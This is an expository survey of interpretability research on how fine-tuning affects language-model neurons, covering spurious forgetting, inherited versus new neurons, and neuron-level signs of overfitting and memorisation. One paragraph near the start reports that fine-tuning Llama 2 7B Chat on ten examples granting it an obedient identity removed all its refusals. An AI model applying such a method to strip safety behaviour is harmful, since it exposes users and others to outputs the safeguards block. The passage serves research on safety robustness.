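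Within 150 steps of training on the new people, accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To see whether the knowledge was still there, Zheng and colleagues copied the model at various points, trained each copy for one pass on questions about half of the original people, and tested it on the other half. A model that had lost those facts should have failed, because knowing one invented person's birthday doesn't help predict another's. Copies taken after the first 150 steps answered nearly 100% of the test questions correctly, and those taken at the end of training on the new people still answered 96% correctly.

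Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. The model kept the facts but lost what they call task alignment, the ability to apply its knowledge to the task. The remaining 4% may be real loss. The result shows that the facts survived, but not that they were easy to recover, because the retraining was extensive and covered around 50,000 people.

A second experiment used much less data. Zheng and colleagues took Llama 2 7B Chat, which refused every harmful request in a safety test, and fine-tuned it on ten examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity. After that it refused none of the requests. Fine-tuning it on another ten examples, which paired harmful requests with refusals, restored its safety score to about 99%. This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge, because the model could have learned a general habit of refusing from scratch with ten examples, whereas it couldn't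 have relearned thousands of unrelated birthdays that way.

Keeping the lowest layers fixed reduced the problem. In the experiment with invented people, it raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, while the other methods that stored no old data reached at most 22%. Like the results of Ye and colleagues, this suggests that changes in the lower layers can strongly affect whether a model answers correctly.

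### Forgetting that reverses itself

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found that old facts can return while the model trains only on new ones. They pretrained a small transformer on two groups of invented people, A and B, and assigned each group a separate half of the possible answers to each question, such as which city a person comes from. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from group B's half. Accuracy on group A collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, then declined again more slowly.

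A simplified model explains the collapse. It represents the question about fact i by a vector

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ

where μ is the same for all facts, eᵢ is specific to one, and α is the strength of the shared part. In a space with many dimensions, the specific parts of two facts are nearly at right angles, so the dot product of any two question vectors is close to α. As in the formula for side effects in a single neuron, this dot product determines how much training on one input changes the response to another. Each step on the new facts therefore moves the internal vectors of all old facts in the same direction, by an amount proportional to α.

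Suppose the model gives "Boston" a score of 5, "Denver" 3 and "Lagos" 2 as the home town of someone in group A. The new people all come from cities in Lagos's half of the list, and training on them raises the score of every city in that half by 4. The model now answers "Lagos", with a score of 6. But Boston is still ahead of Denver, and subtracting 4 from the cities in Lagos's half restores the right answer, Boston. Feature distortion, in contrast, changes some features but not others, so no single subtraction can undo it.

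The recovery depends on normalisation, which rescales the internal vector to a fixed length, so a larger shared shift leaves less room for the part specific to each fact. This does no harm while the specific parts of the new facts still point to wrong answers. Once they point to the right ones, the shift weakens them, and training reduces it again. Without normalisation, the simplified model never recovered. Each old fact also drifts in its own direction, and these smaller changes accumulate, causing the slow decline at the end.

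Palit and colleagues tested this in the transformer by subtracting, for each type of question, the average change in the scores of group A's facts. This removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. The shared shift lowers accuracy by hiding facts that are still stored, while the individual drift lowers it by gradually destroying them.

The researchers found a similar pattern in OLMo 2 1B, a language model pretrained on real text. Its recall of known facts fell when it learned about invented people, then recovered. When it learned the manufacturers of real products, its recall also fell, but it didn't recover. They suggest that the shared shift remained useful with the products because the kind of product is a clue to the kind of company that makes it.

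Palit and colleagues tested whether the old facts were still there by taking the total change in each weight matrix since the start of fine-tuning and removing its largest rank-one component, which has the same form as a LoRA update with r = 1. This restored most of the old facts in both cases, while removing a random component of the same size had no effect. The edit does use the pretrained weights, like the resets of Ye and colleagues, but one component per matrix can hardly contain all the missing facts separately. The main limitations are that OLMo 2 1B was the only pretrained model tested and that the two kinds of new facts differed in more than whether they contained such hints. Palit and colleagues also expect the recovery to be weaker on real data.

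A shared shift could also mislead a study of individual neurons. If fine-tuning adds the same vector s to a neuron's input for every old fact, then wᵢ · x changes by wᵢ · s for all of them. If wᵢ · s is strongly negative, a ReLU neuron may output zero on all of these facts, and TX-Ray would count it as avoided even though the differences between the inputs are intact. Researchers could check for this by subtracting the average change from the layer's inputs and measuring the neurons' preferences again.

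## Are the neurons a fine-tuned model relies on new or inherited?

Fine-tuning doesn't add neurons to a model, but it can give existing neurons new roles. In a model fine-tuned to label film reviews, for example, a neuron may start responding to words of praise during fine-tuning. It may also have responded to praise since pretraining, so that fine-tuning only had to connect it to the right label. The 85 gained neurons in the TX-Ray experiment could include both kinds.

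### Skill neurons

Some early evidence that models inherit these neurons came from prompt tuning, which freezes all the model's weights and trains only a few extra vectors placed before the text. In *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) found that after prompt tuning, the activations of some neurons strongly predicted the task's labels. Disturbing these "skill neurons" made the model much worse at the task. The same neurons also mattered under other training methods that leave neuron weights frozen. Wang and colleagues concluded that the skill neurons most likely came from pretraining.

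This is convincing evidence that the neurons' weights are inherited, since they can't have come from anywhere else. But the trained vectors change the input to each neuron, so its activations on a given text may still be new. The result also doesn't show whether a model would use the same neurons if fine-tuning could change them.

### Neurons that signal a false answer

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, searched six instruct models from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families for neurons that signal a hallucination, meaning a plausible but false answer. They then tested the same neurons in the corresponding base models.

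They asked each model quiz questions ten times over, and kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. At the tokens that contained the answer, they measured each neuron's contribution to its MLP block:

cᵢ = ‖hᵢvᵢ‖ / ‖Σ hⱼvⱼ‖

Gao and colleagues measured each neuron's contribution by dividing the length of the vector it adds to the residual stream by the length of the block's whole output. They then trained a linear probe on these measurements to distinguish the answer tokens of false replies from those of correct replies and from all other tokens. A penalty on the probe's weights limited it to a few neurons, and they call those with positive weights H-neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe used about 0.002% of the neurons, or around nine out of 458,752.

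On new quiz questions, these probes correctly classified 70% to 84% of answers as true or false, depending on the model, compared with 56% to 68% for probes on the same number of random neurons. Most of these probes also worked on questions about things that don't exist, but the one for Llama 3.1 8B was right only 43% of the time, which is worse than guessing. When Gao and colleagues multiplied the activations of the neurons used in these probes by factors of up to three, the instruct models generally became more likely to accept false premises and to give up correct answers when a user objected.

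Gao and colleagues then applied each probe to the corresponding base model without retraining it. Because activations in the two models differ in overall size, they calculated how often the probe scores a randomly chosen false answer higher than a randomly chosen true one (50% by chance), rather than using a fixed threshold. All six probes beat chance on all three sets of questions, and the two for Mistral models exceeded 86% on the quiz questions. The information that distinguishes false answers in the instruct models was therefore already present in the same neurons after pretraining.

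It is less clear how special these neurons were in the base models. There, Gao and colleagues compared the probes with guessing, not with random neurons, even though random neurons did noticeably better than guessing in the instruct models. They also scaled the activations only in the instruct models, so the neurons may have carried a readable signal in the base models without affecting those models' answers.

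In a second test, Gao and colleagues measured how far each neuron's input and output weights changed direction between the two models, then ranked all neurons from most changed (0) to least changed (1). A typical group would have an average rank of 0.5. The H-neurons in Mistral Small averaged about 0.97, so they were among the most stable in the model. In the Gemma and Llama models, the average was above 0.58, which is statistically significant but could mean they changed only slightly less than other neurons.

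Part of this stability may come from how the neurons were chosen. The contribution cᵢ tends to be larger for neurons with long output weight vectors, and an update of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one. A comparison with other neurons whose output weight vectors are equally long would show how much of the difference in stability is not explained by length. The test also left out the gate weights gᵢ, so a neuron could rank as stable even if fine-tuning had changed when its gate opens.

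### Three quarters of the top words stay the same

Davies also compared each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B with the same neuron in the instruct version, again reading its top word from its input weights. The top word was the same for 75.4% of neurons. Almost none would match by chance, because the vocabulary has 128,256 tokens.

The other 24.6% amount to about 113,000 neurons, but many of them may have changed very little. If "dog" and "puppy" have nearly equal scores for a neuron in the base model, a tiny change in the weights can swap their ranking. The method uses only the weights, so it also misses any change in the inputs that reach the neuron.

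The "dog" neuron kept its top word. Davies repeated the earlier test of its effect on the output, fixing its activation at 145 in the instruct model and asking for the model's favourite animal. All five sample answers were about dogs, while the unaltered model also named elephants, cats and sloths. The neuron seems to have much the same effect in both models, at least when its activation is fixed at an extreme value.

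### Neuron rankings across training stages

A more direct way to separate the effect of SFT is to compare checkpoints from successive stages of training. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, did this with OLMoE and Instella, whose developers released checkpoints from several stages. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Zhou and colleagues define the importance of a neuron for a set of texts as

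Iᵢ = √( Σ (p hᵢ)² ) × ‖vᵢ‖

where the sum runs over all tokens and p is the weight the router gives to the neuron's expert, or zero if it doesn't select that expert. The score is large if the neuron adds a lot to the residual stream on these texts.

Researchers ranked the neurons in each layer by importance, separately for several kinds of text such as mathematics, medicine and code. They then calculated the rank correlation between consecutive checkpoints on the same texts. A correlation of 1 means the order didn't change.

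| Training step | OLMoE | Instella |
|---|---|---|
| Base model to SFT | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Later stages, such as preference training | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

The figures are medians over layers and kinds of text. Zhou and colleagues conclude that post-training largely preserves the ranking. It is best preserved in the stages after SFT, where the few changes were mostly inconsistent across sets of texts.

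In Instella, SFT changed the ranking of neurons more than either of the two training stages before it, with a mean correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.92 and 0.93 for the earlier stages. SFT still preserved much more of the ranking than pretraining did. In OLMoE, the correlation between the first and last pretraining checkpoints was only 0.34, so most of the ranking that SFT inherited had formed between those checkpoints.

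Importance measures how much a neuron contributes to the residual stream, not which words activate it. A neuron could therefore come to activate on entirely different words and keep its rank, as long as its contributions stayed equally large.

### Language neurons with less influence after chat training

The evidence so far comes mostly from weights, probes and the size of neurons' contributions. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) used ablation to test whether neurons that matter in a base model still matter after further training. They searched the base model, Llama 2 7B, for neurons necessary for English, Chinese or Vietnamese. Their method divides the model's output score among the neurons, working backwards layer by layer, and selects neurons whose share is occasionally very large in one language but not in the others. They set each language's neurons to zero in the base model, then set the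 same neurons to zero in the chat model.

| Neurons set to zero | Test language | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 45.8% → 34.8% | 47.2% → 44.2% |
| Vietnamese | Vietnamese | 37.2% → 22.3% | 40.7% → 28.7% |
| Chinese | Chinese | 34.7% → 33.1% | 34.9% → 34.6% |

The Vietnamese neurons kept most of their influence, while the English neurons lost most of theirs. Le and Li conclude that some of the neurons they found in the base model still contribute after chat training and others don't. They ablated whole groups, though, so the results don't show which individual neurons still contribute.

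The Chinese neurons are weak evidence either way. In the base model, setting a random group of neurons to zero lowered the Chinese score to 31.7%, a larger drop than zeroing the selected neurons caused. Zeroing random neurons in the base model also lowered the English score by 3.3 points, about as much as zeroing the English neurons did in the chat model. Le and Li reported no random control for the chat model, so we can't tell whether the English neurons still had any special influence in it.

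Another possible explanation for the losses is that chat training made the model's English answers more robust to losing neurons of any kind. Ablating the Vietnamese neurons lowered the English score by 10.6 points in the base model but by only 2.9 in the chat model, while the drop in Vietnamese changed less, from 14.9 points to 12.0. If this explanation is right, the English neurons could still do what they did before chat training, but the model would depend less on them.

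The Vietnamese comparison also has a technical problem, because the base model's score had already fallen below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. The score could hardly have dropped further even if the neurons had mattered more.

Le and Li's experiment can detect neurons that lose influence, but not neurons that gain it. Finding those would require repeating the search in the chat model and then ablating the newly selected neurons in the base model.

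### Similar neuron use, different outputs

Fine-tuning can also change many neurons in the same way regardless of the exact task. In *One Model to Translate Them All?*, Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026) fine-tuned eight copies of Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, each on roughly 5 to 10 million sentence pairs for one direction of translation between English and Hindi, Bengali, Tamil or Telugu. The starting model was already an instruct model, so this was a second round of fine-tuning.

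For every neuron, Gain and colleagues calculated the proportion of tokens on which its gate is positive. They put these proportions for a layer into one vector u, and compared two models a and b by

alignment = (uₐ · u_b) / (‖uₐ‖ ‖u_b‖)

In the middle and upper layers, the fine-tuned models' alignment with each other was typically above 0.98, higher than their alignment with the starting model. Gain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning changed how a largely shared set of neurons behaves, rather than assigning each language its own set. Part of this change must have been common to all the translation models, because otherwise they would be less similar to each other than to the starting model.

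The score of 0.98 is less remarkable than it looks because the proportions can't be negative, which gives even unrelated models a high alignment. If every neuron's proportion were a random number between 0 and 1 in both models, the alignment would be about 0.75. The difference between the two comparisons' scores is therefore better evidence than either score.

The similarity also largely disappears in the last layer. Gain and colleagues compared how the models' last layers arrange sentences relative to one another, on a scale where 1 means the same arrangement. For translations out of English, each fine-tuned model scored 0.15 to 0.29 with the starting model and 0.10 to 0.25 with the other fine-tuned models. The models therefore used similar neurons to produce very different last-layer outputs.

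Merging the models failed. The separate models that translate out of English scored between 12.6 and 29.2 in their own languages on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Four ways of merging their weights gave average scores between 0.3 and 3.6. Averaging models fine-tuned from the same starting point often works, but a shared origin and similar neuron use evidently don't guarantee that it will.

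### A stable ranking with a different top 200

Some of the strongest evidence for change comes from comparing lists of the most important neurons. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) selected the 200 neurons in each model that best distinguished two sets of prompts. The base and instruct versions of Llama 3.2 1B shared 29 of these neurons for capital cities and 39 for subject-verb agreement. The two versions of Qwen2.5 3B shared 58 for capital cities and 24 for subject-verb agreement.

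That sounds like wholesale replacement, but the right comparison is with chance. Suppose a model has 100,000 neurons and we draw two sets of 200 at random. Each neuron in the first set has a probability of 200/100,000 of being in the second, so the expected overlap is

200 × 200 / 100,000 = 0.4 neurons

Even five shared neurons would occur by chance only about six times in 100,000 tries. An overlap of 30 is 15% of the list, but 75 times what we would expect by chance. Some of the model's most important neurons therefore remain on the list after fine-tuning, but most are replaced by others.

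The overlap expected by chance is higher if the top neurons all come from one part of the network. For example, if both lists were drawn from the same 20,000 neurons in the upper layers, it would be 2 instead of 0.4, which is still far below 30.

The list of important neurons can also change from one text sample to another, even in the same model. Zhou and colleagues ran two samples of the same kind of text through the same model and compared the top 1% of neurons in each layer. The two lists overlapped by only 51% to 68%, depending on the model. We can't subtract this directly from the overlaps between base and instruct models, because those comparisons used a different measure of importance and shorter lists. But it does mean that 100% overlap is an unrealistic standard for inheritance.

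Such lists don't contradict the high correlations in OLMoE and Instella. The rank correlation of N neurons is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (N³ − N)

where d is the number of places a neuron moves in the ranking. Suppose fine-tuning makes the top 200 of 100,000 neurons trade places with the next 200 and leaves all the others where they are. The top lists before and after have no neuron in common, but 400 neurons have moved only 200 places each, and ρ is 0.9999999. Even if the top 200 traded places with the bottom 200, ρ would still be about 0.98.

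Random variation has a less extreme effect, but it also changes which neurons rank at the top of the list much more than one would expect from the correlation. In the next table, the neurons' scores before and after fine-tuning are assumed to follow a joint normal distribution (a two-dimensional bell curve).

| Correlation between scores | Neurons that stay in the top 200 of 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.97 | about 140 |
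| 0.85 | about 75 |
| 0.65 | about 30 |

By this calculation, an overlap of 30 would require a larger change than Zhou and colleagues measured in either model. But the two measures differ. A neuron's place in the top 200 depends on the difference between its activations on two sets of prompts, which can change a lot while the neuron's total contribution to a kind of text stays the same.

The results on H-neurons are also compatible with such turnover. Gao and colleagues selected neurons in the instruct model and showed that they were informative in the base model, but didn't check whether a new search of the base model would have selected the same ones. If many neurons carry similar information, as the BERT and RoBERTa experiments suggest for parts of speech, searches of the two models can produce different lists even if every neuron listed is informative in both.

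A neuron's role can also change while its top word stays the same, since the neuron can become relevant to the task without changing its preferences. Researchers who measure only preferences will classify such a neuron as inherited, while those who measure only task relevance will classify it as new.

### Which training stage caused the change?

Most of these comparisons do not show whether SFT or the preference training that usually follows it caused the differences between a base model and its instruct version.

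| Comparison | Training between the two models | Does it isolate SFT? |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Base model to instruct model | No |
| Davies | Base model to instruct model | No |
| Le and Li | Base model to chat model | No |
| Zhou and colleagues | Base model to SFT checkpoint, then later stages | Yes |
| Gain and colleagues | Instruct model to translation model | Yes, but as a second round |

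Uncertainty about which training stage caused a difference weakens evidence for change more than evidence for inheritance. If a neuron's weights hardly differ between the base and instruct models, SFT probably didn't change them much, unless a later stage reversed its effect. But if a neuron has lost its influence, any stage could have caused the loss. The weaker effect of the English neurons in Llama 2's chat model therefore can't be attributed to SFT.

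Another way to separate the stages is to train one base model by two methods. In *PolyFact*, a study of factual questions in 12 languages, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) applied SFT to one copy of OLMo 2 7B and reinforcement learning to another. In their version of reinforcement learning, the model answers each question several times in every language, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. Both copies were trained with LoRA on the same multiple-choice questions.

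Von Rad and colleagues then used LAPE, the entropy measure described earlier, to select the most language-specific 1% of neurons in each model.

| | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Change in English-specific neurons | Very small | 1,671 → 2,310 |
| Largest difference from the base model in cumulative share across layers | 0.5 percentage points | 8.9 percentage points |
| Accuracy on trained question format (nine high-resource languages) | +4.1 points | +2.7 points |
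| Accuracy on open questions (trained languages) | +1.3 points | +8.4 points |

SFT improved accuracy on the multiple-choice questions more than reinforcement learning did, yet it hardly changed how language-specific neurons were distributed over languages and layers. This fits the idea that SFT can use what a base model already has, but the distribution may also have stayed nearly the same because the model learned little. The SFT model improved little on open questions, which had no answer options, and von Rad and colleagues suspect that it mostly memorised the question format in each language.

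The counts can also hide changes, because a model could have a thousand English-specific neurons both before and after training without them being the same neurons. The method always selects 1% of neurons, so any increase for English requires a decrease for other languages. The number of neurons specific to Bengali fell from 424 to 271 under reinforcement learning, but some of those no longer counted may have responded to Bengali as selectively as before and dropped out of the top 1%. Von Rad and colleagues didn't ablate any of the neurons, and they describe the measure as correlational.

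In OLMoE and Instella, SFT changed the neurons more than the later stages did, but in OLMo 2 7B, reinforcement learning changed them more than SFT did. The later stages in OLMoE and Instella started from a model that had already been through SFT, while von Rad and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. They also used LoRA for SFT, on a single narrow task. How much SFT changes neurons seems to depend on what it teaches and what the model had already learned.

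A stronger test would use public checkpoints from just before and just after SFT. Researchers could search each checkpoint separately for task-relevant neurons, then ablate both groups in both models, along with random groups of the same size. A neuron that matters only after SFT would have acquired a new role.

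## Can overfitting be detected from neurons?

Developers usually detect overfitting by testing a model on held-out examples. This test misses overfitting to a shortcut that also works on the held-out examples. For instance, a review classifier that has learned to treat the name Ortega as a sign of a positive review will also do well on held-out reviews if critics liked Ortega's films in both sets. And when labelled examples are scarce, a developer may not want to keep any out of training. In both cases, a warning sign inside the network would help.

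### Networks that depend on single units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, looked for a sign of overfitting in image classifiers. They gave some training images random labels, which a network can learn only by memorising them. They then set a growing number of the trained network's units to zero, in random order, and measured its accuracy on the training images. Networks trained on random labels lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on correct ones. The researchers suggest that memorising each image uses more of a network's capacity than learning a rule does, so removing a random unit is more likely to damage something the network needs.

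The researchers summarise each network by the area under its ablation curve, which plots accuracy against the share of units removed. Suppose we remove 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the units. If accuracy is 100%, 98%, 90%, 60% and 10%, the area is about 0.76. If it is 100%, 70%, 35%, 15% and 10%, the area is about 0.44. The smaller area means that the second network depends more heavily on each unit.

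Few real datasets have random labels, so Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks on the correct labels of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The networks differed only in their starting weights, the order of the data and the learning rate. The five that generalised best were more robust to ablation than the five that generalised worst.

Developers could also use the area instead of held-out data for some decisions. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the area began to fall when training loss and test loss began to diverge, which is when a developer would want to stop training. The researchers also trained CIFAR-10 networks with 96 combinations of learning rate and batch size, and found a rank correlation of 0.914 between area and test accuracy. When they used the area to choose among 48 random combinations, they chose the best one only 13% of the time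 but one of the best five 83% of the time. On average, the chosen network's test accuracy was about one percentage point below the best available.

These networks were trained from scratch, whereas a fine-tuned language model starts with whatever redundancy pretraining gave it. Durrani and colleagues found that sentiment training removed most of RoBERTa's duplicate information about parts of speech. If a fine-tuned model is less robust to ablation than its base model, it may have lost such duplicates without memorising any reviews. A developer would instead need to compare several models fine-tuned from the same base, which Morcos and colleagues didn't test.

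### Selective units are not a warning sign

A network's dependence on single units is different from the selectivity of those units. Morcos and colleagues measure how strongly a unit prefers one class by

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's mean activation on its favourite class and μ_rest its mean activation on all the others. A neuron with a mean of 0.9 on positive film reviews and 0.3 on negative ones has a selectivity of 0.5. The index is 0 for a unit that treats all classes alike and 1 for a unit that is active on only one class.

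A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and the damage from ablating a unit was 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and there was none in later layers.

Ablation can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units, because it removes them from a network that has already learned to work with them. A unit with duplicates can also look unimportant. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed selectivity during training, by minimising

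loss = classification loss − α × mean selectivity

A negative α pushes the units towards treating all classes alike, and a positive α makes them more selective.

For a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, another set of small photographs, reducing mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as without the extra term, and below 0.10 it was worse. In a CIFAR-10 network, reducing selectivity by a factor of 20 lowered accuracy by only two percentage points. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network, and on Tiny ImageNet the largest increase lowered it to about 25%.

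The networks could have spread their selectivity over combinations of units, where measurements of single units would miss it. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations and found that these had also become less selective, except in the last two convolutional layers.

These results don't show that selectivity measures overfitting, so a neuron that responds only to positive reviews is no reason to suspect it. A network forced to have selective units may do worse on new images because it fits all images less well, including its training images. All the networks were also image classifiers. For language models, Leavitt and Morcos cite mixed evidence from ablation. In one study, removing neurons selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective ones. In another, the effect of removing a "sentiment neuron" was unclear.

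### Entropy and mutual information

Bansal, Pruthi and Belinkov (2022), in *Measures of Information Reflect Memorization Patterns*, distinguish two kinds of memorisation. In heuristic memorisation, the network relies on a shortcut, such as the name Ortega. In example-level memorisation, it stores the labels of individual training examples. They expected the two kinds to have opposite effects on how varied the neurons' activations are.

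They measure the variety in one neuron's activations with entropy, calculated over levels of activation rather than over words like the token entropy described earlier. They record neuron A's activation on each example, divide the range of these activations into equal bins, usually 100, and calculate the entropy H(A) from the share of examples in each bin. The entropy is in bits if the logarithms are base 2.

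Mutual information measures how much the activation of one neuron reveals about that of another:

I(A; B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A, B)

Here H(A, B) is the entropy of the pair, calculated from how often each combination of activations occurs. Mutual information is 0 if the neurons vary independently. It reaches its maximum, the smaller of the two entropies, if one neuron's activation completely determines the other's. (For mutual information, Bansal and colleagues use an estimate based on distances between activations rather than bins.)

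One example has four reviews, two neurons, and two bins, "high" and "low". In the shortcut network, both neurons respond to the name Ortega, which appears only in review 1.

| | Shortcut network: A | Shortcut network: B | Memorising network: A | Memorising network: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review 1 | high | high | high | high |
| Review 2 | low | low | high | low |
| Review 3 | low | low | low | high |
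| Review 4 | low | low | low | low |
| Entropy | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

In the shortcut network, the pair has only two combinations, high-high and low-low, so H(A, B) is also 0.81 bits and the mutual information is 0.81 + 0.81 − 0.81 = 0.81 bits. In the memorising network, every review has its own combination, so H(A, B) is 2 bits and the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits. A network needs separate combinations to store arbitrary labels, because they let later layers attach any label to any review.

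If the name Ortega appeared in two of the four reviews, each neuron's entropy would be 1 bit in both networks, and only the mutual information would distinguish the networks. With 100 bins, entropy can differ again, because neurons that detect a shortcut may take only a few values while those in a memorising network take many. But entropy is sensitive to outliers, because a single extreme activation widens the range and makes the others fall into fewer bins, even if the neuron's responses to all other reviews are unchanged.

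### Shortcuts and shuffled labels in language models

Bansal and colleagues planted a shortcut in about 6,000 IMDb reviews that contained either positive adjectives such as "great" or negative ones such as "awful", but not both. The label already matched the adjective in 67% of these reviews. The researchers changed the labels of progressively more of the rest, until the adjective always determined the label in the most extreme training set. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT with six layers, on five such sets. As the shortcut became more reliable in training, accuracy fell on validation reviews that didn't follow it. Entropy also fell, most sharply when the shortcut always worked, and mutual information rose. Entropy changed mostly in the last two layers.

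To study example-level memorisation, the researchers shuffled between 0% and 100% of the labels on 25,000 IMDb reviews. Mutual information fell gradually as the share of shuffled labels grew, but entropy hardly changed until much of the training set was shuffled. In a small network trained from scratch on handwritten digits, shuffling 25% of the labels was enough to raise entropy. The researchers suspect that pretraining makes DistilBERT more resistant to noisy labels. If so, entropy will be least useful for detecting the mild overfitting that developers are most likely to face when fine-tuning a pretrained model.

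A third experiment used a shortcut that occurs naturally in the data, the link between gender and occupation. RoBERTa models learned to predict people's occupations from short biographies, in which most professors, for example, are men. Some models were trained on the original data, and others on data balanced by gender or with words such as pronouns removed. Mutual information was higher in models from which a probe could extract gender more easily. The model trained on the original data had the lowest entropy, but entropy showed no consistent pattern among the others.

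### Choosing a model without held-out labels

Bansal and colleagues then tested whether the measures could rank models by how well they generalise. They compared these rankings with rankings from labelled tests, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of models, 0 if they agree on half the pairs and −1 if they agree on none. They also tried the 2-norm, a simple measure of the size of a network's weights.

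| Models and test | Mean entropy | Mean mutual information | 2-norm of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT with adjective shortcut, validation accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| DistilBERT with shuffled labels, validation accuracy | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| RoBERTa on occupations, ease of extracting gender | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| RoBERTa on occupations, gap in correct predictions between genders | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.60 |

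With five training sets there are ten pairs of models, so a τ of 0.80 means nine pairs were in the right order. Mutual information did well in both DistilBERT experiments. But for shuffled labels, the size of the weights gave a perfect ranking, and it can be calculated without examining neurons or using any reviews. Mutual information was barely better than chance at ranking the occupation models by their gap in correct predictions, which is closer to what a developer would care about.

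The researchers also knew which kind of memorisation to expect. The best model should have the highest entropy with the adjective shortcut and the lowest with shuffled labels. A developer who guesses wrong would rank the models in reverse and choose one of the worst. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that users must know either the kind of memorisation or at least one model that generalises well. A model that both relies on a shortcut and memorises examples might look normal, because the two effects could cancel out.

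A developer also can't set a fixed threshold, because networks with different numbers of layers had entropies in different ranges. The measures vary so much between neurons that small differences in memorisation are hard to detect. Calculating mutual information between pairs of neurons also takes a lot of computation in large models. One layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 MLP neurons, which form over 100 million pairs.

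### Why one-word neurons don't contradict high entropy

Rethmeier and colleagues interpreted neurons with a single preferred word as overfitted, because pruning them lowered only the training score. Bansal and colleagues found high entropy in networks that memorise examples. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because Rethmeier and colleagues looked at the variety of words a neuron responds to, while Bansal and colleagues measured the variety of its activations.

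The two can diverge completely. Suppose we record two neurons on four tokens each, and that different activations fall into different bins:

| Neuron | Activations | Entropy over words | Entropy over activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | archer 0.1, archer 0.4, archer 0.6, archer 0.9 | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Q | great 0.8, dull 0.8, war 0.8, army 0.8 | 2 bits | 0 bits |

Neuron P responds to one word with varying strength, perhaps because the context differs. Neuron Q responds to four words in exactly the same way. P is therefore narrower than Q if we count the words each responds to, but more varied if we measure their activations.

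Over a whole dataset, a neuron that responds only to "archer" would be close to zero on nearly every review, so its activation entropy would be low as well. Bansal and colleagues expect low entropy when a network relies on a shortcut, as it would if it used this neuron to predict a positive label. High entropy instead arises when a network has to store thousands of arbitrary labels. As in the four-review example, it can do so with neurons that each respond to half of the reviews, and none of these neurons has a short list of words. Rethmeier and colleagues pruned 20 neurons out of 1,500, and that many unusual neurons would hardly change a network's mean entropy in either direction.

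### Steering between memorised and inferred answers

The measures so far describe a whole network. In *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2025) instead tried to detect whether a model is about to give a memorised answer to a particular question.

They built two tasks in which the memorised answer differs from the inferred one. In the in-context task, a prompt might say that Vicky and Rose are eagles and that Rose is crimson, then ask for Vicky's colour. The inferred answer is "crimson", but the training data links each name to a few fixed colours, so a model that often saw Vicky described as red may answer "red". In the arithmetic task, the model adds four numbers. If the last two form one of ten special pairs, such as 91 and 497, the training data gives a meaningless code instead of the sum. When a test combines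 a special pair with new first numbers, answering with the code counts as memorisation and answering with the correct sum counts as generalisation.

Huang and colleagues trained GPT-2 models from scratch and fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B with LoRA. They stopped training when a model gave both memorised and inferred answers. At that point in the in-context task, 28% of answers to test questions were memorised and 55% were inferred.

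They then searched for pairs of nearly identical prompts that led to different kinds of answer. For the in-context task, they shuffled the order of the statements, and for arithmetic they swapped the first two numbers. Neither change affects the correct answer, so a difference in activations is more likely to reflect how the model answers than what the prompt contains. They collected 80,000 such pairs for each GPT-2 model and between 6,500 and 13,000 for each task with Llama, then calculated each neuron's mean difference in activation between the two kinds of answer. The differences were small in the early layers and larger in the later ones. Classifiers trained on a layer's activations also predicted the kind of answer more accurately in later layers.

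The neurons here are coordinates of the layers' outputs rather than MLP hidden units, so the results don't identify which MLP neurons memorise.

To test whether these coordinates affect the answer, the researchers selected those most strongly correlated with the kind of answer and shifted each in proportion to its mean difference. The table gives the share of answers that changed to the intended kind.

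| Model and task | Memorised to inferred | Inferred to memorised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, in-context | 83.7% | 35.8% |
| GPT-2, arithmetic | 70.3% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3.2, in-context | 65.9% | 50.9% |
| Llama 3.2, arithmetic | 92.3% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.2 with retrained LoRA weights, in-context | 62.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama 3.2 with retrained LoRA weights, arithmetic | 77.1% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.2, in-context, with neurons from arithmetic | 65.9% | 22.8% |
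| Llama 3.2, arithmetic, with neurons from in-context | 15.4% | 9.3% |

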